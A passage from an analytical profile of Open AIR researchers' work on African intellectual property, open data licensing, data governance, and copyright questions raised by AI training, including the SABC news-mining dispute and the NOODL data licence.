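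The editors also included chapters on discouraging subjects. Ikechi Mgbeoji describes African patent offices as "not fit for purpose", and Bassem Awad and Perihan Abou Zeid write about the lack of biofuel innovation in Egypt.

### Looking ahead to 2035

In 2013 Open AIR also published *Knowledge and Innovation in Africa: Scenarios for the Future*, which describes three plausible futures for African innovation by 2035. Such scenarios help policymakers check whether a plan would make sense in several different futures, rather than forecast which one will happen. According to Open AIR, the scenarios allowed for shocks such as a catastrophic pandemic, seven years before Covid-19 spread around the world. This is a point in the exercise's favour, although many other people had also warned of a pandemic.

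In October 2024, halfway to 2035, Open AIR invited nearly two dozen people from Africa and Canada to a three-day retreat in Quebec to review the scenarios. They discussed whether the forces identified in 2013 still mattered and which later developments the scenarios had missed. They also wanted to improve the method for the next decade. The retreat could find gaps in the scenarios, but it was a weak test of them because the network that produced them also ran the review.

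### Regulation for innovation and climate

Schönwetter's largest current responsibility in the network is directing, with de Beer, a project called Regulation for Innovation Supporting SDGs (the Sustainable Development Goals, the United Nations' targets for 2030). UCT administers the project's IDRC funding of CAD 1,918,700 for 2023 to 2026, or about CAD 480,000 a year. Ncube, Oguamanam, Rizk, Erika Kraemer-Mbula of the University of Johannesburg, and Melissa Omino of Strathmore University in Nairobi support the two directors.

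The project starts from the unequal supply of Covid-19 vaccines. The researchers argue that a scientific breakthrough is not enough if the rules on patents, trade and competition prevent it from reaching the people who need it. They define regulation broadly, to include informal norms and community practices as well as statutes, and they work on three areas:

- *Health.* They study how IP, licensing and competition policy affect access to medicines and vaccines.
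- *Digital governance.* They study how rules on data and cross-border trade affect who can take part in the digital economy.
- *Sustainable economies.* They study how regulation could encourage low-carbon technology under the African Continental Free Trade Area, the agreement that is meant to create a single African market.

The researchers compare laws and policies, and hold workshops with officials and businesses. The workshops give them a better chance of influencing policy than a book would, but also make the results harder to judge, because officials who help to produce a recommendation may be more willing to adopt it, whether or not it is right.

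The copyright project had faced a similar difficulty. Armstrong and colleagues decided not to claim that their research had changed policy, because too many other things influence a government. Instead, they recorded changes in the behaviour of the people they dealt with. This is more honest than claiming credit for a new law, but it doesn't show whether students got more books.

Schönwetter has a smaller part in the Canada–Africa Partnership on IP for Climate Action. De Beer and Oguamanam direct it from Ottawa, and he is one of a dozen other investigators. They want to find out how IP can help clean technology spread. The project runs from 2025 to 2032 with a grant of CAD 2,497,550 from the Social Sciences and Humanities Research Council.

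Suppose a Kenyan company wants to make a solar pump that a foreign firm has patented in Kenya. It could work within the IP system by negotiating a licence, or around the system by building a pump from an openly licensed design. If the owner refuses a licence and no open design exists, the rules block the company. The researchers want to propose changes to the rules for such cases, which they call working "despite" the IP system.

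The plan includes eight case studies and five attempts to contribute to current policy debates at bodies such as WIPO, the WTO and the United Nations climate convention. In two further workshops, participants will test their assumptions against three future scenarios. Work began in late 2025 and early 2026, so it is too early to judge the results.

### The case for firmer protection

The best argument against the network's position comes from people its researchers interviewed or cited. In 2002 the president of the Publishers' Association of South Africa estimated that piracy and illegal photocopying took 40 to 50 per cent of a potential market of R400 million. The authors' representative told Schönwetter, Ncube and Chetty that publishers kept print runs small because they expected to sell only a quarter of the copies, with photocopying replacing the rest. Small print runs make each book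 more expensive, which gives students another reason to photocopy it. Authors also earn less, and writers in African languages, who already struggle to find a publisher, can least afford to lose sales. On this view, firmer protection would eventually give African students more books, including more by African authors.

These figures come from people with an interest in the answer. They also partly depend on how many students who photocopied a book would otherwise have bought it, which nobody had measured. But the argument doesn't depend on exact numbers. If photocopying replaces even a modest share of sales, some books that a publisher could only just afford to print will not be published.

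Armstrong and colleagues reply that Africa "does not need stronger copyright laws", because the laws in all eight countries already meet or exceed international standards. People ignore these laws because they don't know them or can't afford to obey them, and stricter laws would only widen the gap between the law and what people do. The researchers expect enforcement to increase anyway. They warn that if this happens before governments create legal ways to get books, many students will lose their main source of learning materials. Kawooya (2011), in an article for WIPO also called *Access to Knowledge in Africa*, adds that African governments have largely made copyright policy without enough evidence of how their societies work.

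This is a good answer to anyone who wants longer terms or wider rights. South African publishers were fairly content with the Act and mainly wanted clearer regulations and more determined prosecutors, which supports it. It is a weaker answer to the demand for enforcement, because the researchers themselves think that widespread infringement undermines respect for the law and can't last. They would change the law first and enforce it afterwards, which would protect students in the meantime but make publishers and authors wait.

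The argument is also about copyright, and it may not apply to the patents that matter for vaccines and solar pumps. A student can photocopy a textbook in an hour, but a company with the text of a vaccine patent may still lack the equipment and know-how to make the vaccine. Weaker patent rights would help such a company less than weaker copyright helps the student, unless the patent owner also shared its technology.

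## Rules for data and artificial intelligence

Schönwetter's work on data grew out of his work on open licences. As legal lead of Creative Commons South Africa, he took part in talks about how the City of Cape Town should license its data. In 2015 he and two colleagues published a study of the City's decision, with Kenya as a comparison.

### Open data in Kenya and Cape Town

Willmers, van Schalkwyk and Schönwetter (2015) compared Kenya's national open data portal, which opened in July 2011, with Cape Town's, which opened in January 2015. They asked which licences the two governments used and whether a licence is a good sign of how open the data is. They read the policies and terms of use, then interviewed people who worked on the portals about anything that was unclear.

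They distinguish between *gratis* and *libre* data. Anyone can download gratis data for free, but the owner keeps full copyright. Libre data also comes with permission to reuse it. A developer who wants to build an app from a city's list of clinics needs libre data.

Kenya's portal had more than 500 data sets by June 2015, and its terms allowed any reuse, including for profit. Some data sets were labelled CC0, the Creative Commons tool for giving up all rights in a work, some were labelled "Public Domain", and some had no label. A specialist at the portal explained that staff picked "Public Domain" because it was easier to understand and came near the top of a drop-down menu, and that the missing labels were mistakes. The portal listed the national statistics bureau's data as public domain, but the bureau allowed only personal, non-commercial use of the data on its own website.

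Cape Town rejected Creative Commons licences as too generic, because it wanted explicit rules against illegal or inappropriate use. The terms it wrote instead let people use the data free of charge, but prohibit altering any content, or copying the City's intellectual property without written consent. City officials insisted that they meant to allow every kind of use. Willmers and colleagues concluded that the data was gratis but not properly libre.

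Schönwetter was therefore assessing a decision to turn down licences that he had discussed with the City on behalf of Creative Commons. A footnote discloses this, and the City's wording supports the criticism anyway.

The article recommends licensing as a measure of openness, on the grounds that officials who choose an open licence have understood and accepted that strangers will reuse the data. The Kenyan evidence suggests otherwise, since staff chose a label from a menu and a senior manager at the statistics bureau said that hardly anyone there understood the licences.

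### Raw data and locked data

By 2024 Schönwetter was writing about who controls data and who profits from it. In *Governance of Data and Data-driven Technology*, Rizk and Schönwetter (2024) reviewed academic work and reports by international bodies, and mapped the regulators, the existing rules and the gaps. Much of the research came from Open AIR's 2022 scoping study. They selected six challenges for low- and middle-income countries, the World Bank's grouping of poorer economies:

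- *Digital divides.* Poor people, women, young people and rural communities often have less access to technology and fewer chances to create digital content.
- *The data divide and competition.* Large companies can afford to collect and analyse far more data than local start-ups, which makes it hard for start-ups to compete.
- *AI, bias and inaccuracy.* Data often leaves out informal workers, women and migrants, so policies based on it may ignore them. Algorithms can make the errors worse.
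- *Cross-border data flows.* Governments want control over their countries' data, but they also want foreign investment and digital services.
- *Platform work.* Companies that find work for drivers or cleaners through an app control the workers' data, which makes insecure jobs more so.
- *IP, including data ownership.* Existing law often gives no clear answer about who owns data or what AI produces.

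Schönwetter writes about the AI risks of exclusion, bias and concentrated power. He and Rizk also warn that governments can use facial recognition for discrimination and political surveillance.

Rizk and Schönwetter draw on a 2021 report by UNCTAD, the United Nations trade and development body, to argue that poorer countries supply raw data to global platforms and then pay for the "digital intelligence" the platforms make from it. For example, a ride-hailing company could collect data on journeys across Cairo and sell traffic forecasts back to the city. They compare this to colonial-era inequities but don't estimate how much money is involved. The comparison is imperfect because data, unlike exported copper, can still be useful at home after a foreign company has copied it.

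But local people can use the data only if they can get it. Rizk had earlier used the term "data lock" for existing data that others can't readily use. A government might not publish its health statistics, or might publish them without updating them or explaining how it collected them. Companies lock up data too. According to the paper, only three of 22 countries in the Middle East and North Africa have freedom of information laws, although it also mentions a fourth such law, in Morocco.

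The two authors want governments to open up this data while protecting privacy and security. That would help a start-up in Cairo, but it would also help the foreign platforms, which have more computers and staff to use the data. The authors also follow UNCTAD in warning that restrictions on moving data out of the country can drive away investment. Their proposals therefore depend heavily on competition law to limit the power of the largest companies.

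They call three of the six challenges urgent: competition, platform work and IP. In all three, they see inequalities that help large companies dominate. Regulation can make this worse. Egypt's 2019 rules on ride-hailing required payments that small firms couldn't afford, and local businesses thought the government had designed the rules for companies like Uber. More encouragingly, after researchers at Rizk's centre in Cairo assessed working conditions at FilKhedma, an Egyptian platform for home services, the company agreed to adopt a policy that protects workers' data.

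The paper closes with five principles:

1. Regulators should draw on many disciplines, because data affects almost every development goal.
2. The rules of different countries should work together.
3. Governments should use ideas from communities when they make rules, and harmonise the rules nationally, regionally and globally.
4. Regulators should consider when old rules will do and when they need new ones.
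5. Governments should cooperate with one another and with other interested groups, and build strong regulators at home.

These are sensible but very general, and they can conflict. Harmonised rules may leave less room for local needs, a complaint Schönwetter made about the copyright treaties in his thesis.

### Three questions about AI and IP

Rizk and Schönwetter start their discussion of the link between AI and IP with three questions that the UK's Intellectual Property Office identified after a public call for views.

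The first is whether copyright should protect computer-generated works, which have no human author in the usual sense. South Africa's 1978 Copyright Act already protects them, and treats the person who arranged for a work's creation as its author. Rizk and Schönwetter ask whether an AI system can be original, and whether such protection might devalue human creativity. Andrew Rens, whom Schönwetter thanked in his thesis, argues with Msipa and Hlomani in *Generative AI and sustainable creativity* (2023) that copyright shouldn't cover AI outputs, since its purpose is to reward human creativity.

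Text and data mining is the automated analysis of large collections of works or data. Developers usually have to copy the works first, so copyright can hold up AI training if a country has no suitable exception, or only a narrow one. In a companion brief, *Clarifying copyright to enable AI research in Africa*, Rens, Hlomani and Msipa (2023) recommend that African countries clearly authorise AI training in their copyright laws. They argue that AI from richer countries already leaves Africa out, in the data it learns from and in what it produces, so the continent needs to build its own.

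In 2021 South Africa granted a patent that names an AI system, DABUS, as the inventor. Most patent offices and courts have refused to accept AI inventors, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property in Africa*, a 2026 review by CIPIT, the IP and technology law centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi. South Africa's patent office checked the paperwork, but not whether the invention was new or whether a machine could legally be an inventor, so the grant doesn't show that the country had decided to accept AI inventors. Rizk and Schönwetter worry that patents on AI inventions could multiply until new businesses can't avoid infringing some of them.

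They also warn that trade secrets can hide how an algorithm works. But they don't propose legal answers to the three questions. They want more research and a strong role for poorer countries in writing the rules, because some governments are already responding haphazardly.

### Training a language model on the news

Okorie (2025), in *The fair dealing/fair use landscape for artificial intelligence innovation and computational research*, describes a South African dispute over text and data mining. Data scientists at the University of Pretoria wanted to use the text, audio and video on the news website of the SABC, South Africa's public broadcaster, to train models that could sort news by topic, translate it, and identify names and parts of speech in South African languages. Such models need a lot of labelled text, and there isn't much in these languages.

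The group had been asking for permission for several years. After it sent a detailed proposal in April 2023, the SABC offered a free licence, but wanted to keep the rights to its content, translations of it, and any labelled data sets that might make money. A former board member suggested that the broadcaster had been reluctant because it got about 80 per cent of its income from commercial sources and only 3 per cent from the state, so staff may have been afraid of giving away future revenue.

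The researchers would need a licence unless an exception applied, because they have to copy the articles before they can label them and train a model. Okorie, a law professor at Pretoria, argues that fair dealing covers the project. Research is one of the purposes that South African law lists. No South African court had interpreted the word in this context, but Canada's Supreme Court reads it broadly, and South African judges may take foreign decisions into account. Okorie then considers four factors to decide whether the use is fair:

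- *Purpose.* The research is non-commercial, and the group wants to extract patterns from the language instead of giving people news to read.
- *Nature of the work.* News in languages with few digital resources ought to circulate widely.
- *Amount.* The group would copy whole articles, which normally counts against a user. Okorie gives this little weight because training requires the full text.
- *Effect on the market.* A labelled data set doesn't compete with a news broadcast. The SABC could try to sell training licences, but Okorie thinks a public broadcaster shouldn't do so at the expense of research.

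Okorie's conclusion that the group doesn't need a licence is convincing for the written articles. It is less convincing for the audio and video because, as Okorie describes the Act, fair dealing with sound recordings and films covers only criticism, review and news reporting. Okorie also leaves the output of the models for separate study, although the proposal mentions automating news production, and a model that did this well might compete with the SABC.

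The fair use clause in the Copyright Amendment Bill would make the group's case easier to make. Because fair use is open to any purpose, it could also cover research with audio and video. A court would have to weigh the same four factors, and Okorie expects non-commercial research to do better than commercial research.

The Constitutional Court has upheld that clause, but it is unclear how much it would help AI developers. In *Constitutional Court Delivers Landmark but Incomplete Copyright Ruling* (2026), the law firm Adams & Adams reads the judgment as ruling out mass copying to train commercial systems whose outputs compete with the originals. The firm represented one of the outside parties that made arguments in the case. It acknowledges that neither the bill nor the judgment deals with generative AI, so it is applying the court's general reasoning to a question the judges didn't decide.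 Its reading is plausible for a commercial system that writes news, but it would not necessarily prevent a university from training a translation model.

Until the bill becomes law, the Pretoria group would have to rely on fair dealing. Neither the existing Act nor the bill has a specific exception for text and data mining. If Parliament only removes the unconstitutional education provisions, researchers will get fair use but still no explicit permission to train AI.

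### Paying African artists

In Research ICT Africa's *Intellectual property policy for Just AI in Africa* (2025), Rens questions whether easier access for AI developers is good for Africa, arguing that generative AI puts African artists' livelihoods at risk. Developers train it on copyright works, and customers can then get cheap substitutes for human work. This reduces what artists earn, and may also reduce the quality and diversity of what they produce. Companies claim fair use or fair dealing to avoid paying, and can treat their training data as a trade secret, which makes it hard for artists to prove that their work was used. *AI copyright policy considerations for Botswana and South Africa* (Mareka, 2025) discusses compensation.

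This is a good argument against a broad exception for commercial AI. A composer of advertising jingles could lose work to a model trained on the composer's own music. The argument is weaker against the Pretoria project, which would label news to build language tools. Still, a company could later use a data set that researchers made under an exception. Okorie therefore recommends that researchers release such data sets and models under licences that limit them to non-commercial research.

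Rizk and Schönwetter ask for adequate protection for people who create data, but they don't explain who would pay a musician whose songs helped to train a model, or how.

### Open licences and unequal users

A different objection concerns open licences themselves. In *Addressing Inequitable Openness in Licences for Sharing African Data and Datasets*, Okorie and Omino (2025) argue that standard licences treat a large technology company and a small African start-up as equals, although the company has far more computing power and money to use the data. Melissa Omino directs the Strathmore centre and sits on Open AIR's Steering Committee with Schönwetter.

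They illustrate the problem with a story based on their conversations with African data scientists and linguists. In it, four people work with others across the continent to create labelled data in 20 African languages. Their funder releases the data under CC0, which gives up all rights. A global company then uses it to build a translation tool and charges more than local schools, researchers and start-ups can afford. The story doesn't show how often this happens.

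Their response is the Nwulite Obodo Open Data Licence (NOODL), which they developed with other researchers in 2024. It is a single licence with different conditions for two groups:

- *Users in or from Africa and other developing countries* must share anything they make from the data on the same terms. They may use the data commercially only outside those countries.
- *Users from elsewhere* must also share what they make, and must give the community that supplied the data some benefit. This could be money, access to computers or an equal part in the project.

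The licence would stop the company in the story from taking the data and giving nothing back. But one of the four people who created the data runs a start-up, and the licence would also stop her from selling a translation tool at home. That seems a serious drawback for a licence meant to help African innovators. It may also be hard to decide which group a multinational with an office in Nairobi belongs to.

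NOODL also doesn't meet the definition of an open licence that Willmers and colleagues quoted in 2015, which rules out charging for use or discriminating between users. Okorie and Omino object to that idea of openness because it sets the same terms for unequal users. In their paper, Rizk and Schönwetter recommend open data but also object to global companies that take data from poorer countries and keep most of the value. They don't say which concern should come first when the two conflict.

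### A book chapter, talks and Open AIR's AI project

Schönwetter also co-wrote the opening chapter of *Artificial Intelligence and the Law in Africa* (2023) with Ncube, Desmond Oriakhogba and Isaac Rutenberg, according to the book's publisher, LexisNexis. The chapter introduces the challenges and opportunities of AI for Africa. Later chapters by other contributors include Laura Foster's on gender in South African AI policy.

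Schönwetter chaired a session on legal technology and the future of AI in African law at a University of Cape Town conference. He is also listed in *AI Standards for Global Impact*, a report by ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, on meetings at the 2025 AI for Good summit. His name appears next to those of WIPO officials, including its head of global health, so he probably took part in the workshop on AI for health that ITU, WIPO and the World Health Organization organised, though the list does not show what he argued there. WIPO contributed a panel on managing IP so that more people can benefit from AI in healthcare, according to Heng's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) For Good* (2025).

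Open AIR now has a project, Catalysing AI's Potential in Africa through Intellectual Property Innovation, on the questions that he and Rizk left open. Open AIR lists Okorie and Teshager Dagne of York University in Toronto as the project's leaders. Schönwetter is involved through his seat on the Steering Committee, which guides the project. The University of Pretoria administers it, and it runs from 2025 to 2028 with CAD 744,300 from IDRC, according to Open AIR's annual report. The researchers plan 15 detailed case studies and want to work directly with at least five national and two regional IP offices.

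CIPIT reviewed the African Union's 2024 AI strategy and policies from seven countries, and found that they all treat IP as important but contain little on training data or the ownership of AI outputs. The strategies are generally non-binding. The Open AIR project's first study, the *State of intellectual property governance of artificial intelligence in Africa Report* (2026), covers ten countries, including South Africa, and examines whether their existing IP laws are clear and adequate for AI.
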